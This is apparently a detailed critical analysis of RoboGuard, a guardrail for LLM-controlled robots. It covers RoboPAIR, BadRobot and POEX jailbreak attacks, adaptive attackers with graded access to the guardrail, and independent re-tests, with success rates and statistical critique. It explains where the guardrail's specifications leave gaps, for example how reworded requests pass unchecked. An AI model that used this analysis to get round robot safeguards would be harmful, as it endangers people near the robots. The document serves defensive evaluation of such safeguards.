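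The team tested 35 instructions, five wordings of each behaviour, both as direct requests and as RoboPAIR attacks. The planner refused every direct request. The guardrail reduced the success rate of the RoboPAIR attacks from 100% to 0%.

A score of 0 out of 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent. If each attack had an 8.2 percent chance of success, 35 independent attacks would all fail with a probability of 0.918³⁵, or about 5 percent. The 35 instructions again come in groups, with five wordings per behaviour, so the real limit is probably higher.

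To explain why the guardrail did better on the robot than in simulation, the researchers write that the real surroundings were large and cluttered, but that in simulation they could generate increasingly difficult scenes. That is plausible, since they could add people and hazards to a simulated map at will. But the difference may also be due to chance. If the true success rate of attacks on the robot were also 2.3 percent, 35 independent attacks would all fail about 44 percent of the time.

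On either account, the simulation gives the better estimate of how often the guardrail fails, because it includes more runs and, according to the researchers, harder ones. The physical trials are useful because they show that the guardrail can work with a map that a robot builds from its own sensors as it moves, which a simulation that starts from a finished map cannot show.

### Different rules for different jobs

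A designer may want other safety rules for other work, so the researchers also tested two alternative sets in simulation. Each set came with two of the seven harmful behaviours:

| Job | Safety rules | Harmful behaviours tested | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster response | do not obstruct first responders; avoid hazardous areas | blocking an emergency exit; entering a keep-out zone | large indoor space |
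| Construction assistance | respect privacy; do not harm others | covert surveillance; colliding with a person | outdoor space |

The disaster-response robot has no privacy rule because its job is to find victims, and the construction robot may enter hazardous areas because it works in them. The researchers matched the harmful behaviours to the rules, so these trials test only whether the guardrail enforces the rules it has. For example, no trial asked the disaster-response robot to carry out covert surveillance.

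The guardrail cut RoboPAIR's attack success rate from 97.5 percent to 2.5 percent, and direct requests never succeeded. These results appear in a table titled "Disaster response rule set", with no separate figure for the construction rules. Ravichandran and colleagues write that performance was consistent across both rule sets and that the guardrail allowed only one unsafe behaviour.

The table appears to combine the two jobs. Each job had 20 instructions, made up of two behaviours in ten wordings each, so the smallest possible rate above zero for one job is 5 percent. The reported rates of 2.5 percent with the guardrail and 97.5 percent without it fit 1 and 39 successes in 40 pooled runs. If so, the guardrail let through one attack in 20 under one set of rules and none in 20 under the other, but the paper does not identify which.

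These trials show that a designer can replace the rules without rebuilding the guardrail, and that the guardrail still blocks most prepared attacks afterwards. They are too small to show whether either set of rules works as well as the original three. One success in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, and no successes in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 14 percent.

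### From "below 2.5%" to "below 3%"

The abstract of the first version of the RoboGuard paper, from March 2025, reports that the guardrail reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. The abstract of the version that the journal accepted in February 2026 reports a drop from over 92 percent to below 3 percent, although its introduction still says below 2.5 percent. The project page by Ravichandran and colleagues also uses 3 percent. Articles about RoboGuard may quote either figure, depending on which version their writers read.

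The change in the headline does not reflect a worse result. In both versions, RoboPAIR's success rate is 92.3 percent without the guardrail and 2.3 percent with it, and the template's is 82.3 percent without and 0.9 percent with. Only the figures for direct requests differ. The unguarded rate went from 1.25 to 1.3 percent, which is rounding, and the guarded rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The first version's results section already described the guarded rates as below 3 percent. Both headlines are consistent with the measured 2.3 percent, and they differ by about one run in 210.

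The wording around the figure matters more than the half-point. Both abstracts attribute the reduction to simulation and real-world experiments together, but the percentages come from the simulations alone. The abstracts also refer to "worst-case jailbreaking attacks", and the project page says the result holds "even in adversarial settings". But the 2.3 percent comes from prompts that RoboPAIR had prepared against the unguarded planner. In the first version, adaptive attackers who could see the specification succeeded more than 3 percent of the time, so neither headline figure covers them.

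## Were attackers who knew the guardrail modelled, and how well did they do?

Ravichandran and colleagues also modelled informed attackers by running RoboPAIR directly against the guarded robot in simulation, with four levels of access to the guardrail. An attacker that saw only the guardrail's decisions succeeded in 2.5 percent of runs, and one that saw everything the test exposed succeeded in 5.2 percent. The attacker was always GPT-4o with five tries per run, so these rates apply to an informed attacker that makes only a few attempts.

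### What each attacker could see

The adaptive loop works like the one that prepared the earlier attacks, except that after the first try the attacker also receives information about the guardrail, which it can use in its remaining four tries. The four attackers differ in what that information contains:

- The black-box attacker received the guardrail's decision to pass or reject the plan.
- The grey-box attacker with world-model access received the decision and the guardrail's map of regions and objects.
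- The grey-box attacker with specification access received the decision, the safety rules, the LTL formulas for each rule, the root-of-trust LLM's reasoning and a verdict on each action in the plan.
- The white-box attacker received all of this.

Even the black-box attacker knew how RoboGuard works. Its standing instructions explained that the guardrail turns safety rules into LTL formulas for the current map, and they included general advice on using the feedback.

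The levels also overlap more than their names suggest. Every attacker sees the planner's answers, and in both of the attacks in the paper's appendix, the planner names the people on the map and the regions they are in. A black-box attacker can therefore learn part of the world model without direct access to it. The formulas reveal more because they name the regions and objects that are off limits, and the reasoning explains why. The formulas omit whatever the root-of-trust LLM considered harmless or overlooked, so an attacker also needs the world model to see what is missing.

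### How often each attacker succeeded

The table compares the four results with the prepared RoboPAIR attack. The last column gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result.

| Attacker | ASR | Approximate successes in 210 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared attack, no access | 2.3% | 5 | 1.0% to 5.5% |
| Black-box | 2.5% | 5 | 1.0% to 5.5% |
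| Grey-box, world model | 2.9% | 6 | 1.3% to 6.1% |
| Grey-box, specification | 3.8% | 8 | 1.9% to 7.3% |
| White-box | 5.2% | 11 | 3.0% to 9.1% |

Only the black-box attacker and the one that saw just the world model stayed within the headline figure of "below 3%".

The intervals are calculated as if the 210 runs were independent, so they understate the uncertainty, because the instructions are grouped. The paper also prints a standard deviation beside each rate, such as 5.2 ± 0.7 percent for the white-box attacker, which could make the rates look more precise than they are. A rate of 5.2 percent in 210 independent runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so 0.7 is too small to be the margin of error.

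It may instead be the spread across the three kinds of environment. If the 11 white-box successes were split 4, 4 and 3 across them, the standard deviation of the three rates would be 0.7 points, and similar splits reproduce the figures for both grey-box attackers. The white-box attacker would then have succeeded at similar rates in all three. This is only a guess, since no split of the five black-box successes reproduces that attacker's figure.

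### Did knowing more help?

Ravichandran and colleagues write that the rates under adaptive attack "did not significantly change" from the non-adaptive setting. They add that the rate tends to rise slightly as the attacker gains access, and that the system may still be susceptible to a strong adaptive attacker.

The statement about significance is defensible. If the prepared and white-box attacks were equally effective, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 5 against 11 successes about one time in five. But the test was too small to show that the attacker's knowledge makes no difference. If the true success rates were 2.3 and 5.2 percent, a test with 210 runs per attack would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 670 runs per attack.

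The two attacks without access to any internal state did worst, the two with partial access did better, and the white-box attack did best. If access made no difference, this pattern would have a 1 in 30 chance of appearing, since it fits only 4 of the 120 possible rankings of the five attacks. This is modest evidence that knowledge helps attackers. An outside re-test by Taheri and colleagues also suggests that it does.

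Both rates are far below the 92.3 percent that RoboPAIR achieved without a guardrail, and by that comparison the increase is "marginal". But the failure rate rose from about one run in 43 to one in 19, which more than doubles the remaining risk. For anyone who expects informed attackers, 5.2 percent is the better planning figure, and the true rate could be 9 percent or more.

### Why knowledge helps when the attacker cannot change the specification

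Knowing the guardrail helps an attacker find harmful plans that φ_safe permits. Taheri and colleagues say this explains their white-box results, because the exposed rules and formulas show which conditions the specification covers, and the attacker can then aim for a hazard it misses.

A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are k different routes to a particular harm in a scene, and the specification covers each one with probability c, independently of the others. All k routes are covered with probability c^k, so the probability that at least one is open is:

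P(gap) = 1 − c^k

If the specification covers each route with probability c = 0.98, the probability of a gap is 2 percent with one route and 9.6 percent with five, even though the root-of-trust LLM is equally reliable on each. A prepared attack tends to produce the planner's most likely harmful plan, so it tests close to one route (k = 1). An attacker who can see the map and the formulas can consider all five. To reduce the probability of a gap to 2 percent with five routes, the specification would have to cover each one with probability 99.6 percent.

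Assuming independence probably makes the guardrail look worse than it is. One language model writes all the formulas for a scene in a single response, and once it notices a person in a room, it may cover several routes to that person. If it always covered either every route or none, the probability of a gap would stay at 2 percent however many routes there were. The calculation also gives only the probability that a gap exists, and an attacker may fail to find it.

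If the prepared attack's 2.3 percent is taken as the chance of missing one route, the white-box rate of 5.2 percent corresponds to a k of about 2.3. This number may be low because the test robot, which can only drive, map and inspect, has few distinct ways to do harm, or because there were more gaps that GPT-4o did not find in five tries. In either case, a robot with an arm would have more possible routes.

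The attacker also has only indirect control over the plan. The appendix describes one white-box attempt to knock a road sign or similar object onto a pedestrian. The attacker knew why the guardrail had rejected the previous plan and revised the instruction, but the planner then produced a plan to drive to the pedestrian's region, which a formula prohibited. A revision has to keep the planner following the instruction and the plan harmful while satisfying every formula, and a change that helps meet one of these requirements can make another fail.

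The 5.2 percent attack success rate may understate how often the guardrail misses harmful plans, because an adaptive run can also fail when the planner refuses or writes a harmless plan. Ravichandran and colleagues do not report how often that happened. If, for example, half the white-box runs never produced a harmful plan, the guardrail would have missed about one in ten of the harmful plans it checked.

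### How strong was the attacker?

The attacker was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and so no more capable than the root-of-trust LLM, which ran on the same model.

The attacker also had few chances to learn from the guardrail's feedback. It could submit only five instructions, and it wrote the first before receiving any feedback. The paper lists 15 LLM queries per attack, but a query is a single call to a model, and each of the five rounds used three. RoboPAIR involves four models, so the count seems to leave one out, and the paper does not identify which.

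More tries might have made a large difference or almost none. Suppose that a run counts as successful if any of its five tries gets through, and that every try has the same independent chance. An overall rate of 5.2 percent then implies about 1.1 percent per try, and longer runs would do much better:

| Tries per run | ASR if tries are independent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 19% |
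| 50 | 41% |

At the other extreme, most maps may have no gap for the harm in question, and the attacker may quickly find the few that exist. Extra tries would then leave the rate near 5 percent.

An attacker's success rate is more likely to level off over repeated tries against RoboGuard than against a chatbot filter, because RoboGuard's specification should stay much the same between tries if the map doesn't change. If the specification covers every harmful plan, rewording the prompt won't help the attacker. But the level at which the success rate would stop rising is unknown. The paper gives only totals. Success rates for each round would help, because a rate that stopped rising after the third round would suggest that the attacker had found most of the successful attacks it could.

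An adaptive attack can still be weak. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a study of a different robot defence, used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to revise its attacks based on the planner's last response. The planner complied in 36 of 60 trials, a lower rate than with fixed templates. A low success rate for an adaptive attacker can therefore mean either that the defence is good or that the attacker is poor at revising its attacks.

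### What the attacks cost

Ravichandran and colleagues argue that attacking RoboGuard takes more tokens than running it. They compare the tokens used by one check, about 4,330 on the office floor, with the tokens needed to generate an attack. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Attacker | Tokens per attack | One check as a share | Five checks as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
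| Black-box | 20,471 | 21% | 106% |
| Grey-box, world model | 24,524 | 18% | 88% |
| Grey-box, specification | 52,516 | 8% | 41% |
| White-box | 36,446 | 12% | 59% |

Ravichandran and colleagues state that the guardrail uses between 12 and 21 percent of the attackers' tokens, but their table gives a range of 8 to 21 percent. The stated range leaves out the grey-box attacker with specification access, and so understates the guardrail's advantage. That attacker's row is odd, because the white-box attacker received the same information plus the world model and should have needed at least as many tokens. The two rows may have been swapped, or the runs may have differed in some other way. The first version of the paper has the same figures and range.

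A bigger problem is that the comparison is between one check and a whole attack. An attacker who submits five plans triggers five checks, which use about 21,650 tokens in total. That is slightly more than the black-box attacker uses and over half of what the white-box attacker uses. The guardrail could avoid most of this by reusing its specification while the map stays the same, though the paper does not describe this. The operator must also check every legitimate plan, so the guardrail uses tokens even when nobody is attacking.

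A successful attack also uses few enough tokens that their cost alone is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. The white-box attacker uses 36,446 tokens per run and succeeds 5.2 percent of the time, which works out to about 700,000 tokens per success. The black-box attacker uses about 820,000 per success. These are averages over many behaviours and maps, so they do not mean that someone could repeat one attack until it worked.

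Access to the robot may be a more serious constraint. Huang and colleagues point out that attacks that need many queries are slow and costly when interaction is limited, for example to voice commands for a commercial robot. Failed attempts on a real robot may also attract attention. A limit of five attempts is reasonable enough for an outsider with such restricted access, but much too low for an insider or anyone who can practise on a copy of the system.

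### Comparison with the standards for adaptive tests

Most of the standards for this kind of test come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, such as an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the lessons of many failed defences into a checklist. They warn readers not to follow it mechanically, and the items about image classifiers have no direct equivalent here. The items below do apply:

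| Recommendation | RoboGuard's adaptive tests |
|---|---|
| Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works | Yes, even for the black-box attacker |
| Attack the complete defence | Yes, the loop ran against the planner and guardrail together |
| Change the attack's objective to suit the defence | Partly: the attacker had new instructions, but the paper describes no change to the judge |
| Try a range of different attacks | No, all four attackers used RoboPAIR |
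| Check that doubling the number of rounds adds nothing | No result in the paper |
| Plot the success rate against the attacker's budget | No result in the paper |
| Compare attacks case by case | No result in the paper |

RoboGuard's evaluation accounts well for the attacker's knowledge, which many evaluations neglect. Carlini and colleagues base this part of the checklist on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They consider protection against an attacker who does not know about the defence a bare minimum. By that standard, RoboGuard's headline figure of 2.3 percent comes from its least demanding RoboPAIR test.

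The principle also supports treating the white-box rate as the best of the four adaptive rates to quote, because RoboGuard's security shouldn't depend on hiding its specification. A defender may keep some information secret, but Carlini and colleagues expect a secret to be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. RoboGuard's specification meets neither condition. The designer can't simply replace it, because it follows from the safety rules and the robot's surroundings, and an attacker can learn something about what it forbids from each decision.

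Even that rate may be too low for an attacker with full access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running several attacks and counting a case as a success if any of them succeeds. An attacker with white-box access could use any of the four RoboGuard attacks, because that access provides the information they all rely on. If the four attacks faced the same 210 cases, at least one succeeded in between 11 and 30 of them, or 5.2 to 14.3 percent. The lower figure applies if the white-box attack succeeded everywhere the others did, and the higher if no two attacks succeeded on the same case. The results for individual cases would give the exact rate without new experiments.

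The lack of variety among the attacks is harder to fix. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks against one recent chat model and recorded success rates from 0 to 94 percent, so resistance to one method is weak evidence of resistance to the others. RoboGuard should be less sensitive to these differences than a chat model because it has a separate formal check, and many of the differences are in how the attacks get the model to comply. But attacks also differ in how well they search for gaps, and RoboGuard's tests covered only one search method.

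Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because attacking each defence takes careful work specific to it. Nasr and colleagues later found that many published defences for language models also failed against attacks tailored to them.

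RoboPAIR is an automated attack, but unlike those available in 2020, it uses a language model that can read a description of the defence and change its approach, which is a form of tailoring. How well it does this depends on the model, and GPT-4o's small gains are a reason for caution about its ability to tailor attacks. The black-box attacker did barely better than the prepared attack, even though it knew how the guardrail worked and received a decision after each try. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that adaptive attacks outperform all others, because if they don't, the adaptive attack may not be working properly. Here, the result could equally mean that the guardrail had few gaps to find.

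### What the tests did not cover

Several kinds of attacker remain untested in RoboGuard's published experiments:

- attackers with tens or hundreds of tries;
- human experts, working alone or with a language model;
- attackers that use a more capable model than GPT-4o;
- people who can interfere with the robot's surroundings or sensors.

The method doesn't cover the last group, because Ravichandran and colleagues leave perception to separate safeguards. Someone on site might be able to move an object or hide a person from the cameras, so access to the robot's surroundings could matter more than access to its formulas.

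All the adaptive attacks also took place in simulation with the original three safety rules. The trials on the physical robot and those with other safety rules used only direct requests and prepared attacks, so they didn't test the guardrail against an attacker who adapts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, so designers who change the configuration need a new attack to test it. New safety rules or a new root-of-trust LLM could close some gaps and open others, and the 5.2 percent figure might not apply to the changed system.

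No published test appears to have used a frontier model from 2026 as the attacker. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to run RoboPAIR. The attack loop targeted the planner and didn't respond to the guardrail. Taheri and colleagues attacked the guarded system directly but do not name the attacker's model. They ran every component of the systems they tested on GPT-4o, except in one comparison that used Gemini-3.1-flash-lite instead and did not include the adaptive attack.

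A newer model could help either side. An attacker using one might be better at comparing a map with a list of formulas, and at writing instructions that lead the planner to a particular plan. A newer root-of-trust LLM might write more complete specifications, and Ravichandran and colleagues expect better models to help the guardrail handle larger maps and more rules. It is unclear which side would gain more if both upgraded. The defender is worse off if only the attacker upgrades, which could easily happen if a robot keeps its original guardrail model for years.

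## Do the results hold when other groups test the guardrail?

RoboGuard's low failure rates roughly hold on the tasks it was designed for, but not on other tasks. Three outside groups published tests in 2026. Taheri and colleagues re-ran the original 70 instructions and measured an attack success rate of 5.7 percent for prepared attacks and 10 percent for a white-box attacker. Wang and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated home, where it only halved the share of attacks that ended in harm. *RoboJailBench*, by Yeke, Cai and colleagues, tested RoboGuard on still images, where the guardrail stopped just over a third of the RoboPAIR attacks that worked without it. The guardrail stopped none of the harmful requests that had been reworded to sound ordinary.

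The two weakest results came from attacks that weren't designed to target the guardrail, so attackers' knowledge of how it works can't explain them. They must come from differences in the robots, maps, safety rules and kinds of harm tested, or in how each group counted a success.

### A re-run with the original instructions

Taheri and colleagues stayed closest to the original experiment. They used the 70 harmful instructions from the RoboGuard paper, gave the robot the same functions, and ran the mapping software that the RoboGuard team had used on its Jackal robot. Without a guardrail, 69 of the 70 RoboPAIR prompts led to a harmful plan.

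The table gives their four results for RoboGuard. The counts and the approximate 95 percent intervals are calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Successful attacks | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, prepared attack, GPT-4o | 4 of 70 | 5.71% | 2.2% to 13.8% |
| Original instructions, white-box attack, GPT-4o | 7 of 70 | 10.00% | 4.9% to 19.2% |
| Original instructions, prepared attack, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 7 of 70 | 10.00% | 4.9% to 19.2% |
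| Longer mixed instructions, GPT-4o | 9 of 97 | 9.28% | 5.0% to 16.7% |

The white-box attacker ran its loop directly against the guarded robot and saw the same internal state as the original tests' attacker, which succeeded in 5.2 percent of runs. Taheri and colleagues do not say how many attempts their attacker had, which could matter a lot.

Their 10 percent is almost double the original 5.2 percent, but it comes from only 70 instructions. Its interval runs from about 5 to 19 percent, which just includes the original rate. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this big about one time in six. Pooling the two tests gives 18 successes in 280 attempts, or 6.4 percent, with an interval of roughly 4 to 10 percent. That is probably the best single estimate for this robot and these seven behaviours, though it assumes that the two attackers were equally strong.

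The prepared attack also succeeded more often than in the original test, 5.7 percent of the time compared with 2.3 percent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four.

In both studies, white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the guardrail, succeeded more often than prepared attacks. In the original simulations, 11 of 210 white-box attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 210 prepared attacks. In the re-run, the counts were 7 of 70 and 4 of 70. Combined, that is 18 successes for white-box attacks and 9 for prepared attacks, out of 280 each. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine, so the pooled difference is not significant by the usual standard, though an independent group did find a difference in the same direction.

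These calculations again treat grouped instructions as independent. The grouping may matter more here, because Taheri and colleagues describe a single semantic graph, whereas Ravichandran and colleagues randomised their maps. If all 70 instructions shared one map, one missing formula could explain all four of the prepared attack's successes.

Taheri and colleagues also designed RuleGraph, a rival guardrail that let no attack through in these tests, so they had little reason to spend time making RoboGuard perform as well as it could. But their figures for the original instructions are close to the RoboGuard team's, so a serious bias seems unlikely.

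The testers don't list the safety rules they gave RoboGuard. This probably matters little for the original instructions, because the RoboGuard team's three rules had already produced formulas against all seven behaviours.

### What happened to the other instructions

The re-run also recorded what the robot did when the attack failed. All 70 instructions are purely harmful, so the right response is to refuse. With RoboGuard on, the robot refused 58 of them and produced a harmful plan for 4. For the other 8, it produced a harmless plan that was incomplete or pointless. The unguarded planner never produced such a plan, so these eight were probably second attempts, written after the guardrail rejected the first.

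With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a Google model, in place of GPT-4o, the robot refused 51 instructions, produced harmful plans for 7 and did neither for 12. This suggests that the guardrail isn't tied to one company's model. It is weak evidence about which model is the better root-of-trust LLM, because the swap also changed the planner and a difference of three successful attacks could easily be due to chance.

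The 97 longer instructions come from Compound, a new set by Taheri and colleagues. Most combine several ordinary household tasks with a single harmful one. The setting is also new for RoboGuard. The layouts come from scans of real buildings, with hazardous objects added, and the robot has nine skills, including grabbing things, opening doors and switching on appliances. Without a guardrail, every instruction led to a harmful plan.

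RoboGuard let 9 of the 97 attacks through, not much worse than on the original instructions. Its usefulness changed more. It handled only 16 instructions correctly, meaning it completed every legitimate task and left out the harmful one, or refused if nothing in the instruction was legitimate. The other 72 ended in a full refusal that dropped legitimate tasks, or in a faulty but harmless plan.

This happens because RoboGuard is designed to accept or reject whole plans. Here the planner put the harmful task into every plan it wrote, so blocking that task also blocked the harmless ones. Many of the 16 correct results may be refusals of purely harmful instructions. A user who deliberately slips a dangerous step into a list of chores has little claim to having the chores done, but a user who asks for something hazardous by mistake would lose them too.

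### Household hazards in a simulator

Wang and colleagues, who had no guardrail of their own to promote, compared six existing guardrails on the same simulated robot. They used 300 unsafe instructions from SafeAgentBench, a public collection of household tasks. The instructions cover ten kinds of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. The robot had 17 skills and worked in more than 80 simulated floor plans. GPT-4o was the planner in the main tests, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, was the planner in a second set.

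They used five attacks, all aimed at the planner. Three came from BadRobot, a set of jailbreaks published in 2024. One of these rewords the request to sound ordinary, and the other two insert it into fixed templates. The remaining attacks were RoboPAIR and POEX, which automatically refines an instruction against a smaller open model for up to 20 rounds before trying it on the planner. None of the five attacks received feedback from the guardrail.

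The study reports the bypass rate, which counts unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and the hazard success rate, which counts those that end in the intended harm. For tasks with a defined end state, a program compares the final state of the objects with the harmful goal. For the rest, GPT-4o compares the robot's actions with a reference plan and decides whether the harm occurred.

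These are the results with GPT-4o as the planner:

| Attack | Hazard success, no guardrail | Bypass rate, RoboGuard | Hazard success, RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRobot, reworded request | 32.43% | 85.91% | 15.77% |
| BadRobot, first template | 55.29% | 80.47% | 28.96% |
| BadRobot, second template | 48.12% | 78.31% | 22.37% |
| POEX | 53.20% | 78.52% | 22.82% |
| RoboPAIR | 49.66% | 87.03% | 29.35% |
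| Average | 47.74% | 82.05% | 23.85% |

On average, the guardrail intervened in fewer than one in five episodes, yet hazards became half as common. The contrast was sharper with DeepSeek-V3.2, where the bypass rate was 92.67 percent but the hazard success rate fell from 41.91 to 23.70 percent.

### How the two measures can lie so far apart

Part of the gap arises because many jailbroken plans fail even without a guardrail. The unguarded robot caused the intended harm in only 47.74 percent of episodes. When the planner refuses or writes a harmless plan, a guardrail is right to let it through, but the episode still counts as a bypass. The 82 percent figure is therefore not the share of dangerous plans that RoboGuard missed.

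But failed plans can't explain the whole gap. If the attacks that got past the guardrail had been as likely to cause harm as attacks in general, the hazard success rate would have been at least 82.05 percent of 47.74 percent, or about 39 percent, whereas the measured rate was 23.85 percent.

The guardrail might have been selective and caught the most dangerous plans. But there is a limit to how much that can help. Let B be the bypass rate, and let h₀ and h₁ be the hazard success rates without and with the guardrail. If every plan that passes runs exactly as it would have done on the unguarded robot, each intervention can prevent at most one hazard, so:

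h₁ ≥ h₀ − (1 − B)

With the average figures, the right-hand side is 47.74 − 17.95, or 29.8 percent, and the measured rate is about six points below this limit. The rate is also below the limit for each of the five attacks with GPT-4o and each of the five with DeepSeek-V3.2, where the average shortfall is eleven points. Most of the attacks have around 300 episodes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

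Wang and colleagues credit replanning, in which the planner receives the violation and tries again after RoboGuard rejects a plan. They write that this can steer the robot away from harm even when the guardrail doesn't detect a violation at first. Taken literally, this explanation doesn't fit their definition of a bypass, because an episode with no intervention has no replanning. The numbers would make sense if only a final stop counts as an intervention, since an episode in which the guardrail rejected one plan and accepted a safer one would then count as a bypass.

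The study's results for AgentSpec support this reading. AgentSpec is a guardrail that blocks single actions but can't trigger replanning. Its bypass rate was nearly the same, at 80.47 percent, and its hazard success rate stayed at 35.55 percent, above the limit. If replanned episodes do count as bypasses, RoboGuard must have flagged at least 24 percent of the attacks, because the hazard success rate fell by 24 points. Connecting RoboGuard to the simulator could also have altered the robot's plans in some other way.

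The hazard success rate is the more useful of the two measures for judging how safe the robot is. It also allows a comparison with the unguarded robot, which has no bypass rate. By this measure, RoboGuard helped substantially in the home but still left half the hazards in place. In the original simulations, it left only about one in forty of RoboPAIR's successes.

### Safe household tasks

Wang and colleagues also ran 300 safe instructions. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboGuard wrongly intercepted 3.34 percent of them. In the same set of tests, it intervened in only 7.33 percent of the attacks, so it was only about twice as likely to stop an attack as a safe instruction. Even allowing for replanned episodes missing from the count, these low rates suggest that the specification seldom applied to what the robot was doing.

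The guardrail was also slow. Its own processing took an average of 7.59 seconds per episode, most of it presumably spent writing the specification. With GPT-4o as the planner, safe tasks took 2.77 times as long as they did without the guardrail, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 they took 15 times as long. Ravichandran and colleagues had measured the overhead of a check in tokens and found it small. The delay may be a bigger problem for a robot that has to repeat the check every time its map changes.

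Wang and colleagues do not say which safety rules or world model RoboGuard used, but they do report that it worked from text alone. The GPT-4o planner had access to camera images, so the guardrail may have had less information about the scene than the planner.

### Still images and accept-or-deny answers

Yeke and colleagues, at Purdue University, built their benchmark from 590 scenes. Each scene is an image with one harmful and one benign goal that a robot could pursue there. For 500 scenes, the researchers took images from five public datasets of robots and self-driving cars and used a Google model to write the goals. For the other 90, they wrote the goals themselves, five pairs for each of 18 kinds of harm, and generated images to match. The robot's model was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots.

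The benchmark uses RoboPAIR and the three BadRobot attacks. The researchers generated the RoboPAIR prompts first and then ran the stored prompts against each defence, so this test was also non-adaptive. The table compares the two strongest attacks.

| Source of scenes | Scenes | RoboPAIR: no guardrail, then RoboGuard | Reworded request: no guardrail, then RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (robot arms) | 100 | 17%, then 15% | 37%, then 37% |
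| RoboVQA (longer tasks) | 100 | 78%, then 53% | 96%, then 96% |
| RH20T (arms touching objects) | 100 | 69%, then 46% | 99%, then 99% |
| Robo2VLM (robot arms) | 100 | 25%, then 24% | 29%, then 29% |
| PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 100 | 70%, then 46% | 98%, then 98% |
| The researchers' own goals | 90 | 81%, then 31% | 94%, then 94% |

When the results are converted into counts, RoboPAIR succeeded in 332 of the 590 scenes (56 percent) without a guardrail and in 212 (36 percent) with RoboGuard. The reworded requests succeeded in 444 scenes with or without RoboGuard. The two fixed templates were weak even against the unguarded model. RoboGuard reduced one from 129 successes to 114 and left the other at 53.

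RoboGuard also accepted the benign goal in all 590 scenes.

Yeke and colleagues had to adapt RoboGuard considerably to run it on the benchmark. The guardrail needs a map, but the benchmark has only pictures, so a vision-language model (a model that reads images as well as text) wrote a map from each one, following the examples in RoboGuard's code repository. The researchers used the repository's default safety rules, added functions for picking up and placing objects, and removed the function that lets the robot ask the user for clarification. They also patched the software because faulty formulas from the root-of-trust LLM could crash it. They describe the adaptation as a best-effort attempt. The maps can be downloaded from Yeke's project page.

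Nobody executed a plan, even in simulation. The unguarded model answered "okay" or "deny" to each request. For RoboGuard, a script counted an attack as successful only if both the guarded system and the unguarded model accepted it, so RoboGuard could never score worse than no defence.

### Why the reworded requests all passed

The guardrail stopped 120 of RoboPAIR's 332 successful attacks but none of 444 reworded ones, a difference that needs explaining. If it had randomly rejected each reworded plan with even a 1 percent probability, the chance of no rejections in 444 would be 0.99⁴⁴⁴, or about 1 percent.

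Yeke and colleagues point to the step before the check, where the planner turns the request into calls to the robot's functions. Words such as "boiling" or "violently" can be lost in this step. For example, the project page pairs a harmful goal, breaking a bottle by slamming it into an open drawer, with a benign one, putting the bottle away carefully. With functions for picking up and placing, both goals can become the same two calls. The automaton checks only the calls, so any formula that blocked the harmful plan would also block the benign one.

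This may make the result look worse than it is. A robot that carried out those two calls would place the bottle in the drawer at its usual speed and break nothing, but the benchmark would still record a successful attack because the guarded system accepted the request. The benchmark's ASR is closer to a bypass rate than to a rate of harm, and nobody knows how many of the 444 plans would have hurt anyone or damaged anything.

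The same can't be assumed for every category. A plan to drive into somebody has to include going to where that person is, which a formula can forbid. Yet all the reworded requests in the physical-safety group, which includes collisions with people, also got through. Either the maps written from the images lacked the people and hazards that a formula would need, or the plans no longer contained the dangerous action, or the specification was wrong. The published totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

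### The test conditions side by side

The last column of the table gives the number of successful attacks with the guardrail as a share of the number without it, which allows a rough comparison between studies whose unguarded robots failed at very different rates.

| Test | Robot's actions | Safety rules | World model | Attack aimed at | Who judged success | Successes that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
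| Ravichandran and colleagues, prepared RoboPAIR | drive, map, inspect | three, published | robot-built graphs, varied at random | planner | not specified | 2.5% |
| Taheri and colleagues, original instructions, prepared | same | not listed | graph from the same mapping software | planner | LLM, verified by people | 5.8% |
| Taheri and colleagues, original instructions, white-box | same | not listed | same | planner and guardrail | LLM, verified by people | 10% |
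| Taheri and colleagues, mixed instructions | nine household skills | not listed | scanned buildings with added hazards | planner | LLM, verified by people | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, five attacks | 17 household skills | not listed | not described | planner | simulator state or GPT-4o | 50% |
| Yeke and colleagues, RoboPAIR | original functions plus pick up and place | repository defaults | graph written from one image | robot's model | script reading accept or deny | 64% |
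| Yeke and colleagues, reworded requests | same | repository defaults | same | robot's model | script reading accept or deny | 100% |

The share of attacks that still succeed against RoboGuard rises far more when the test moves away from the original setting than when the attacker gains access. In the re-run, it rose from 5.8 to 10 percent when attackers could see everything the test exposed. In the simulated home, it reached 50 percent with attackers who knew nothing about the guardrail.

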